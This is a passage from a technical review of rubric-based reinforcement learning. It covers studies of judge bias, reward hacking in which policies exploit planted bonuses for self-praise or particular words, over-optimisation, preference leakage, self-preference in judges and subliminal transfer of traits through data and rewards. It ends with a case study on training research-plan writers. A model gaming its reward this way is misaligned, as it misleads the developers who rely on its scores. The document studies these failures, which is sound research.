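A stronger judge can't fix an omission, because it grades only what the rubric lists. Still, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Judge errors must therefore have caused part of the decline, and better judging removed much of that part. The remaining decline is consistent with faults in the rubrics, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by adding penalties and training again.

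The judges' preference for the untrained model also depends on how the researchers worded the prompt. Even the prompt without a rubric lists qualities to rate, including conciseness. In it, the researchers told the judges to count false claims and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. The prompt is therefore a general rubric that penalises the faults the training rubrics neglected. Judges who wanted thorough answers might have preferred the trained policy more often. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the untrained model won about 57 per cent of the comparisons that had a majority winner. The same training raised scores on the doctors' own rubrics by about ten points, so whether the policy improved depends partly on how much one values coverage.

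Shortening the answers doesn't necessarily restore the appropriateness they lost through training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one version of rubric training made answers 42 per cent shorter but no more appropriate. The experiments also suggest that adding up points causes much of the harm. Fine-tuning a model to imitate answers released with *RubricHub* raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas using the rubrics as an additive reward, even with new weights, left it at 25.3. In medicine and dialogue, having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score worked much better than adding up separate verdicts, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points.

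Rubrics written from documents have the same imbalance, perhaps a stronger one, because a document supplies facts for an answer to include but seldom lists the mistakes a model might make. The negative criteria in ARES only partly correct this, because some of them penalise missing facts. This is an inference from the rubrics' format, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not study ARES.

A rubric's wording matters as well as its coverage. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that rewording a rubric can change the behaviour of models trained on judgments made with it.

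### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, several biases operate at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer with a rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The policy trains on the total, and the first judge's score serves as the clean reward. The four features they used were particular words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format.

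They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instructions and on medical questions, which made eight runs. In six of them the policy began to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues dated the start to the point where the total had pulled away from the clean reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio below, which they measured in the first 60 steps, compares how often good and poor answers had the feature. A value above 1 means that it was more common in good answers. The last column gives the score after training on IFBench for instructions and on HealthBench for medicine:

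| Training questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

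In both sets of questions, the policy began exploiting features later when they were rarer in good answers. A plausible explanation is that, early in training, rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that accompany them, so the policy produces those features more often and collects the bonus more often. However, each ordering is based on only three runs.

The table also suggests that a bias that appears late can still be harmful. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage in both sets, possibly because it was more common in poor answers, so reinforcing it may have reinforced their other faults too.

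A model's ability to produce a feature also limits its exploitation of that feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent of the time. The format also spread more slowly once the policy had begun to exploit it. A larger bonus made exploitation begin sooner, but the format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

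Planted biases removed most of the benefit of training and sometimes left the policy worse than the untrained model. On IFBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, but all three biased policies ended below the untrained model's score. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the biased policies improved by a small part of that amount, and the one that learned self-praise fell well below the untrained model.

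No exploitation appeared in the two remaining runs, with blessings on instructions and the format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced these features by chance and might have found them with more training. That fits the calculation showing that a criterion every answer fails has no effect until one answer passes. CHERRL doesn't test the smallest biases. Even a bonus of 0.3 is large compared with the 0.02 in the length example, so the claim that a tiny bias can steer training still rests mainly on the mathematics.

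### Training past the peak

Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher reward still means better answers. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. Measured quality rises and then falls while the reward keeps increasing.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics from *RubricHub*, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the training judge graded the model on questions from other tests. In medicine, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. In science, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent.

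If Claude were stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower but have the same shape, so a fixed bias can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. Claude could still have become stricter as the answers changed in style, but the answers also got visibly worse. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every science answer also reached the length limit, so some of the fall in the science score may come from answers that were cut off.

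This study and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues share a judge, a source of rubrics and one author, so they are not fully independent. Fan and Yoon provide a useful check because they trained on rubrics written by doctors. Training rewards rose with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, but scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. Careful rubrics are not enough if the judge is weak. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite work on training models to write research plans, where gains measured by the training grader might not carry over to stronger graders.

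Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly ignoring 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step. They graded all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. With half of the criteria ignored, Claude's late average was 30.1 in medicine instead of 28.2, and 57.4 in science instead of 50.4. The peaks hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so the method mostly helped when training went on for too long.

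Stopping at the peak would be simpler, but the training reward doesn't show where it is. Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign of the peak that doesn't require repeated grading by three outside models. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, that likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside models' scores.

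In the same experiment, the untrained medical model's answers scored 0.75 with the outside models when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Even after training, the model never scored above about 0.38 without the rubric in view. It could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, and its main problem was not knowing what they would reward. A model in that position can raise its score by learning what rubrics usually reward, so patterns that recur in rubrics across the whole dataset are especially influential.

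### When rubric training helps

Rubric training can nevertheless produce real gains, some of the clearest on PubMedQA, where a model reads the summary of a medical study and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. Fan and Yoon used a standard form of rubric training with a fixed rubric and judge. Accuracy rose from 52.6 to 72.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 44.2 to 70.0 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 48.0 to 51.6 for a small Gemma model. Accuracy here is the percentage of correct final answers, so a judge's bias toward long or confident writing can't inflate it.

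The rubrics in this experiment had two advantages. Each contained the known right answer, and three of the six criteria penalised faults such as unsupported claims. Fan and Yoon then made the judge check separately whether the required content was present and supported, and revised the rubrics during training. Accuracy rose further, to 78.4, 76.8 and 72.0 per cent for the three models. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

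*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge with a program wherever possible. For a question about the time on a clock, a model extracts the time from the policy's answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. Optional criteria earn points only if the answer has met the essential ones, so extra detail can't make up for a central mistake. On 15 tests of image understanding, the trained model averaged 4.7 points more than the original and 0.8 to 1.7 points more than models trained only on right-or-wrong answers. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same tests to choose the best saved version of each model.

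ARES also improved on several tests, and the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B gained about ten points on HealthBench. Training with rubrics need not make answers longer, either. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) adjusts rewards for the difficulty of each criterion, and its policies scored 1.7 points higher than those from standard training while writing shorter answers. Yang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, but this did worse than leaving the weights alone. Such a method can give a biased criterion extra weight because that criterion reliably separates answers.

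Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the easiest way for the policy to raise its reward. If padding an answer raises the reward as much as improving it, training will favour padding, because a model can pad an answer on any subject. Training helps when the judge requires the actual content, the rubric penalises the faults that come with easy gains, and the run stops before only those gains remain. Source documents can help with the first condition by supplying specific facts for a judge to look for. The developer usually has to add penalties that the document doesn't suggest to meet the second, and a test that doesn't use the training judge to meet the third.

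## When the synthesiser, the judge and the trained model are related

Checking a policy with a second judge helps only if the two judges make different mistakes, and related models often make the same ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of relation. The same model can fill two roles, as in SPICE, where one model both writes and answers the questions. One model can inherit from another by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its output, as the small rubric writers trained on *RubricHub* inherit from GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Or the models can belong to one family, like the two Qwen models that serve as judge and policy in ARES, and so share a design and much of their training data.

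Judges, like question checkers, can miss mistakes they share with the model whose output they assess. Suppose the trained model has wrongly learned that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. A judge that has learned the same falsehood will pass the model's answers even if the rubric penalises unsafe advice, so training does little to correct the mistake. If the synthesiser has learned the falsehood instead, the rubric may not mention alcohol unless the source document does.

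### A closed loop

In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which all three roles start from the same model. A *Challenger* reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related documents and writes an open-ended task, such as a long question or a planning problem. A *Solver* must complete the task by searching, without being given the article. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, writes a rubric from the article and grades the answers.

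Training alternates between the Challenger and the Solver. As in SPICE, the Challenger earns most for tasks of medium difficulty, which here means an average rubric score of 0.5 for the Solver. The Solver then trains on tasks with an average between 0.2 and 0.8. The judge also rejects tasks that are too vague to look up or that have nothing to do with the article. The table gives averages over eight open-ended tests:

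| Model | Before training | Trained on about 9,000 curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

A GPT model graded these tests, so the gains don't come just from the models grading their own outputs. Scores on short factual questions also rose, by 7.8 to 13.8 points. A closed loop can therefore produce real improvement, at least over a short run. The Solver trained for 60 steps in total, far fewer than the roughly 240 after which medical scores began to fall in *Rubric Dropout*.

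The loop also depended on safeguards that the researchers added from outside. The judge tends to favour long answers, so Kwan and colleagues multiply the rubric score by a factor that shrinks once an answer passes a certain length. When they removed this penalty, Qwen3-8B ended at 32.8, well below its starting point. Without the checks on the tasks it ended at 37.4, because the Challenger increasingly wrote generic tasks that didn't draw on the article. The researchers could guard against these two faults because they knew about them, but nothing in the loop would reveal a preference that nobody had anticipated.

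They also varied the size of the judge from 4 to 32 billion parameters, which changed the average by only 0.7 points. Changing the model that wrote the rubrics mattered more: the smallest one lowered the average by 2.8 points, while the largest raised it by 0.5. Rubrics from the smallest model often left out the facts in the article, so any answer on the right topic could pass. This test covered a single round of 20 steps, which may be why the judge mattered so much less here than in the longer runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. It also varied only model size, so we can't tell from it whether a rubric writer from another model family would have done better.

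### Preference leakage

*Preference leakage* is the inflation of a model's scores that occurs when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. Let *G* be the model that generates the data and *S* the student trained on it. Let *J* be a judge related to *G*, and *J′* an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. Leakage occurs if

E[score by *J* of *y*] > E[score by *J′* of *y*]

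where E is the average over questions and over the student's answers *y*. A judge that is simply generous would also satisfy this inequality, so in practice one has to compare students.

Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the students compete in pairs, with the same three models as judges. If W(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of model *i*, the excess for that student is

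excess(*i*) = (W(*i*, *i*) − *m*) / *m*, where *m* is the mean of W(*i*, *i*) and W(*i*, *j*)

The preference leakage score is the average of the excesses for the two students. Suppose each judge prefers its own student in 60 per cent of the comparisons. Each student then wins 60 per cent with its own judge and 40 with the other, the mean is 50, and the score is 10/50, or 20 per cent. Averaged over two sets of test questions, the results were:

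| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B as student | Qwen-2.5-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama may mean that these judges rate each other's students fairly, or that the two judges have similar preferences. The score compares the judges with each other, so it can't detect a preference they share.

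The researchers then varied the relation between the generator and the judge, using the Mistral student and the GPT and Gemini models:

| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

Leakage grew with the share of generated answers in the training data, and no share was small enough to rule it out. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

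Much of this bias seems to come from presentation. When a Qwen model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of the three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time, so the answers do contain detectable traces of their source.

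The score depended heavily on the training method. It was the 23.6 per cent given above when the student was fine-tuned on the generator's answers, but 5.2 per cent when the student learned from the generator's choices between pairs of answers. Rubric training is closer to the second method, since the policy learns from verdicts on answers instead of from another model's text. A document-based pipeline is most exposed to this bias if its developer fine-tunes a policy on the synthesiser's reference answers and then has a related model judge the result.

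### When a judge grades its own answers

A rubric might limit such favouritism, because a yes-or-no question about one requirement leaves less room for taste than an overall impression does. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with twelve models that both wrote answers and judged them. In two of the tests, a program could determine the correct verdict. One used instructions such as avoiding commas, and the other used 5,685 checks on computer programs, where the judge had to predict whether the code would pass.

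They looked only at criteria that an answer had really failed, and calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that passes 15 per cent of its own failed answers and 10 per cent of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, meaning it is 50 per cent more likely to pass a failed answer if the answer is its own. On instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly beyond chance. On code, eight were clearly beyond chance, and several exceeded 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and the smallest Qwen model had 2.2.

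GPT-5's ratio on code was about 20, but it misjudged only 3 per cent of all the checks, and a ratio of two small shares can easily be large. A strong programmer's mistakes are also harder to spot than a weak one's, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the three harder ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is consistent with no self-preference there.

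"Preference" may be a misleading word for some of this bias. A model that misread a problem when it wrote the code will probably misread it again when it grades the code. Disguising the code's style would not correct that error, because the judge isn't responding to style.

Having doctors write the criteria, as in HealthBench, doesn't prevent self-preference. The researchers compared each judge's scores on HealthBench with a majority vote of five models from different families, after allowing for how generous the judge was in general. Gemma 3 4B, one of the least accurate judges, gave itself 10.9 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Some judges gave themselves no advantage, including Llama 4 Maverick (−0.2) and GPT-OSS-120B (−1.1). Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

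These figures matter most for comparing models. In group-relative training, every answer comes from the same policy, so a bonus the judge gives to all of them cancels out, but false passes that depend on an answer's content do not. If three of eight answers contain an error that the judge also makes, the judge won't penalise them for it and may score them above a correct answer that is weaker in some other respect. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train any models.

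### Traits in unrelated text

The cases so far involve features that a reader could find in the answers. *Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and later experiments mostly copy their design. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of random numbers. A program discards every output that contains anything but numbers. A student model, which starts as a copy of the teacher without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences. It then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

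Two explanations appeared in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The researchers obtained one by averaging the difference that the cat instruction makes to the teacher's activations. When they added this vector to a model without the instruction, the model produced number sequences that passed on the trait. Removing the vector from the instructed teacher stopped nearly all of the transfer. During training, the student's activations shifted in much the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. The explanation also helped predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer.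 For four animals, the vector for that animal had no effect on the model's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences reached the student.

Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to the training method, LoRA. This method fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. The capacity of this addition depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer peaked at middling ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. A student trained on wolf data under Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers with that instruction and about 13 per cent without it.

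The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and Nief and colleagues found that the single strongest direction in the added weights accounts for most of the effect at ranks below 64. They dispute whether this is a general way for students to take on a teacher's state or a fragile effect that occurs only in certain settings.

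Later evidence counts against calling the transfer only an artefact. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, by training all its weights with plain gradient descent, so transfer requires neither LoRA nor the adaptive training algorithms that Blank and colleagues thought necessary. They also found that, after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference, the power of the teacher's steering vector no longer predicted transfer. This weakens part of the case for the steering account, though the result comes from a much smaller model.

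They also found transfer between different models, which earlier work had mostly failed to detect. The table covers students that learned from number sequences. The middle column gives the share of runs in which the student favoured the animal more than any student in the control group did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
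| Same design, different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A teacher that is a different model from the student therefore transfers unwanted traits less effectively, but it can still transfer them. Some of the stronger transfers between Pythia models appeared only after training long enough to damage the student's general use of language, so effects of that size may not occur in ordinary practice.

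The student can also pick up a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and other things. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's preference for some other answer increased more than its preference for the teacher's answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald shifted its student more towards green than towards emerald. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known preference could miss the change.

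### Can rewards carry a hidden trait?

In the standard design for subliminal learning, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In rubric training, the policy writes its own answers and gets one score for each. A rubric with ten criteria allows at most 1,024 patterns of verdicts, and the policy learns only from the weighted sum of the verdicts. That score carries far less information than a teacher's text, or than the teacher's signal in some of Tang, Anand and Paulo's experiments, where the students wrote the text but the teacher supplied a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens at every position.

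Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge can pass a trait to a student model through rewards alone. The students, a Llama and a Qwen model each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by how likely it was to write that list itself, and the student trained on these scores with the group-relative method. For comparison, a second run started from the same weights and used a judge that preferred a different animal.

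After 80 steps, a shift towards the judge's animal was statistically clear in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Six of the 17 used lists containing only numbers. In two combinations, the researchers also tried training on the average of the two judges' scores, which removes the difference between the animals, and the transfer disappeared in both. This is good evidence that rewards can transfer a trait that nobody could find in the text.

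The effects were tiny, however. The relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7 per cent on average between the paired runs. The animals that students actually named changed in only two of the twelve combinations checked, which could be chance given the number of tests. Kim and Choi also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed a clear shift, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it.

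Transfer through this hidden channel depended heavily on how closely the models were related, and belonging to the same family was not enough. None of the 46 usable combinations showed clear transfer when the judge came from the other family. Nor did any of 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, although half of those judges belonged to the student's own family. Each of these judges did favour some lists because of its animal, but not the lists that would have moved the student.

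A rubric judge's verdicts also reveal less about the judge than those of Kim and Choi's judge. A rubric judge reports whether an answer contains something, and a slight difference in how natural a sentence seems will seldom change that verdict. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) supports this. Its judges picked the better of two answers, and transmission was weaker when they wrote out their choice than when the researchers read it from the judges' internal probabilities. With written choices, a judge whose bias came only from an instruction had no significant effect.

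Neither experiment used rubrics, so any conclusion about rubric rewards is an inference, but the results suggest the risk is small. Visible biases are a larger risk, since CHERRL's planted preferences for certain words and for self-praise changed what policies wrote within a few hundred steps. Subliminal learning in its original form becomes relevant if the developer first fine-tunes the policy on reference answers, because the policy then learns directly from the synthesiser's text. Subliminal learning would be more likely if the synthesiser and the policy started from the same base model.

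### What unrelated models buy

Using unrelated models reduces several of these problems with little downside. Preference leakage fell from 23.6 per cent with the same model to 2.8 per cent with a distant relative, and hidden transfer through rewards became undetectable with a judge from another family. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of five judges, each from a different family, self-preference on instructions fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose.

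The quality of the judges contributed more to that improvement than the variety of families did. Being unrelated to the trained model does not make up for a judge's weakness. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini graded a Qwen policy, a model from a different company, yet most of the new credit it gave was eventually false.

A majority vote helps less when the judges share more of their mistakes. Suppose each of five judges gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 9 times. If all five make the same 50 mistakes and their other mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 51 times, and adding more judges that share those 50 mistakes will never bring the number below 50.

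Models from different companies may still share mistakes, so a company's name is only a rough guide to independence. The models learn from much of the same web text, some of it selected with the help of a Llama model's scores. Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models, as with the rubric writers trained on *RubricHub*. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, and note that there is no settled way to measure this.

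In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback is more open to correlated errors the less it depends on independent evidence. Source documents supply some of that evidence, which gives document-based rubrics an advantage over those a model writes from memory. But changing the judge may not correct errors that come from the documents. If an old web page leads to a rubric that penalises giving peanuts to babies, judges from five companies can all apply the criterion correctly and reward the outdated advice.

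## A worked case: rewards for research plans drawn from published papers

Research plans are difficult to grade because carrying one out can take months. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write such plans, using goals and rubrics that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. The team, mostly at Meta, published its prompts, tested versions of the pipeline with parts removed, and had human experts judge the result. Readers can therefore look for bias at each stage and sometimes see how much it mattered.

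### From a paper to a reward

The researchers built separate datasets for machine learning, medicine and eight subjects from the preprint server arXiv, and trained a model on each. The machine-learning set has 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR, two leading conferences.

The synthesiser, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, reads a paper and describes up to three ideas in it that seem new. For each idea it writes a research goal, 15 draft criteria and a reference answer, here a plan summarising what the original researchers did. Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet scores all of these, keeps ten of the criteria and picks the best sample from each paper.

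The policy is Qwen3-30B, and the judge is a frozen copy of the same model. The policy sees only the goal, while the judge also sees the criteria and the reference plan. For each criterion, the judge lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. The guidelines cover completeness, detail, overlooked flaws, justification, cost, ethics and consistency. A criterion counts as met only if the plan breaks none of them:

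reward = criteria met / number of criteria − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan runs past 750 words or lacks the required format. A plan that meets six of ten criteria earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. The researchers added the limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments.

This all-or-nothing rule keeps scores low. If a plan had a 90 per cent chance of satisfying each of the seven guidelines, independently, it would have only a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of meeting a criterion.

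One goal in the test set is to design a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The other five, which the policy has to anticipate, include learning by trial and error and a rule for when to stop editing.

### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 per cent of the comparisons, and where all three agreed, it won 31 times and lost twice. Its average score was 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model. The experts also compared the plans on five qualities:

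| Quality | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence that the training worked, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. After catching an annotator using a language model during a pilot, the researchers hid white-text instructions in the task that would affect the answers of anyone who pasted it into one.

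Feasibility here means avoiding unnecessary steps and complexity, so the experts thought the trained model's plans were better but overcomplicated. Some of the complexity seems to come from the criteria drawn from papers. In a test with a smaller model, Goel and colleagues compared training on the full rubric with training on the seven general guidelines alone. Model judges preferred the plans from full-rubric training 63.4 per cent of the time overall, but only 16.2 per cent on feasibility. Each criterion gives credit for including something in the plan, and only the guideline on cost discourages adding more.

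The Qwen judge also applied that guideline badly. It graded the plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude graded them as less efficient. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this bias and reply that the plans are meant to assist scientists, who can remove unnecessary steps. An experienced scientist probably can, but it would be harder for the average graduate student, whom the experts were told to imagine carrying out the plan.

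### Stopping before the scores part

From about step 120 of the machine-learning run, the Qwen judge's scores kept rising while Claude's diverged from them. This over-optimisation occurred even though the judge had a rubric for every goal. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the Qwen judge's scores.

They used Claude's scores to choose the version from step 100, so the final model avoided this late decline. The experts assessed that same version, so the loss of feasibility they found had already occurred by step 100. An outside judge can show when to stop training, but a bias that acts from the start will already have affected the model by then.

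A stronger training judge might have helped. With the smaller policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with the 30-billion-parameter one raised the score from 21.7 to 23.3 under otherwise similar settings. The researchers say they chose self-grading partly because developers of the most advanced models have no stronger model to use as a judge.

### What the model jury adds

No experts assessed the plans for medicine or the arXiv subjects. There the evidence comes from a jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet. All three gave the trained models higher rubric scores in every field, and the average gain was between 12 and 22 per cent of the starting score. The researchers also had the jury compare plans without the paper-specific rubrics, using the instructions written for the experts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the trained model:

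| Field | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2 | 80.0 | 51.8 |
| arXiv subjects | 55.9 | 64.8 | 29.3 |
| Medicine | 60.7 | 69.1 | 28.5 |

In medicine, Claude scored the trained model's plans at 43.5 per cent using the rubrics, up from 38.8 for the untrained model's, but it seldom preferred the trained model's plans when it judged without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal in the combined verdicts of three judges on medical answers. For the research plans, the other two judges still favoured the trained model.

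Claude's disagreement is weak evidence that the medical plans got worse, because its preferences on machine learning goals were a poor match for the experts'. It agreed with the majority of experts on 50.0 per cent of those goals, compared with 73.9 per cent for Gemini and 75.3 per cent for GPT-5. For example, one plan claimed to need no human annotation but relied on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits, a contradiction that GPT-5 and Gemini flagged but Claude did not.

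The jury's majority vote agreed with the experts on 69.2 per cent of goals. That sounds better than it is, because both groups usually favoured the trained model and would often have agreed by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.297 implies chance agreement of about 56 per cent, since (0.692 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562) = 0.297. Goel and colleagues say the grades are noisy for single plans but useful in aggregate. Aggregating reduces random errors, but it does not remove a preference that all three judges share, such as one for detailed plans. In medicine there are no expert judgements that could reveal such a preference.

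Newer models also have trouble judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton reported in *TASTE* (August 2026) that the best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' choices on 60 per cent of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable wrote very little reasoning.

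### Only accepted papers

Every machine-learning paper in the corpus had passed peer review, and the test goals came from roughly the top 2 per cent. With few failures in the corpus, the criteria could reward features common to successful papers even if those features didn't cause the success. The study can't show whether this happened, because the goals the experts saw also came from accepted papers.

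The arXiv set offers only a partial comparison, because preprints need not pass peer review but many are later accepted somewhere. On the arXiv test goals, the model trained on medical papers averaged 32.1 per cent across the three judges, slightly above the 30.6 per cent for the model trained on arXiv papers. Goel and colleagues speculate that this is because preprints are lower in quality, but the medical model also trained for 140 steps instead of 100. Abandoned projects are also missing from both sets.

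The evidence therefore neither supports nor rules out this bias, and the paper's section on limitations doesn't mention it. The bias could be tested directly, since ICLR makes rejected submissions public. The researchers could train one model on accepted papers and one on rejected papers, then have experts compare the two models' plans.

The pipeline also leaves out papers longer than 15,000 words. This limit could remove certain kinds of work, such as long mathematical proofs, but the study doesn't report which papers it excluded.

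### Criteria written in hindsight

Researchers starting a project don't know which idea will work. Llama sees the finished paper when it writes the criteria, so it may treat the idea that worked as the one a good plan needs. The process encourages this, because the prompt calls for a goal that tests whether another researcher can come up with "the specific insight" in the paper, and Claude checks that the goal does so.

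As safeguards, the researchers told Llama to include features that any solution must have and to leave out results and minor details, because a problem can have several valid solutions. They also told the judge to accept different design choices if the plan justifies them.

The example about software tools shows how far these safeguards go. The untrained model's plan was to record how language models use the tools and to revise the documentation when the same problems recur. All three jury members failed it on three criteria that the goal didn't state:

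- **Trial and error.** The system should learn through repeated attempts, as people do. The plan learns from attempts made in ordinary use but doesn't run its own.
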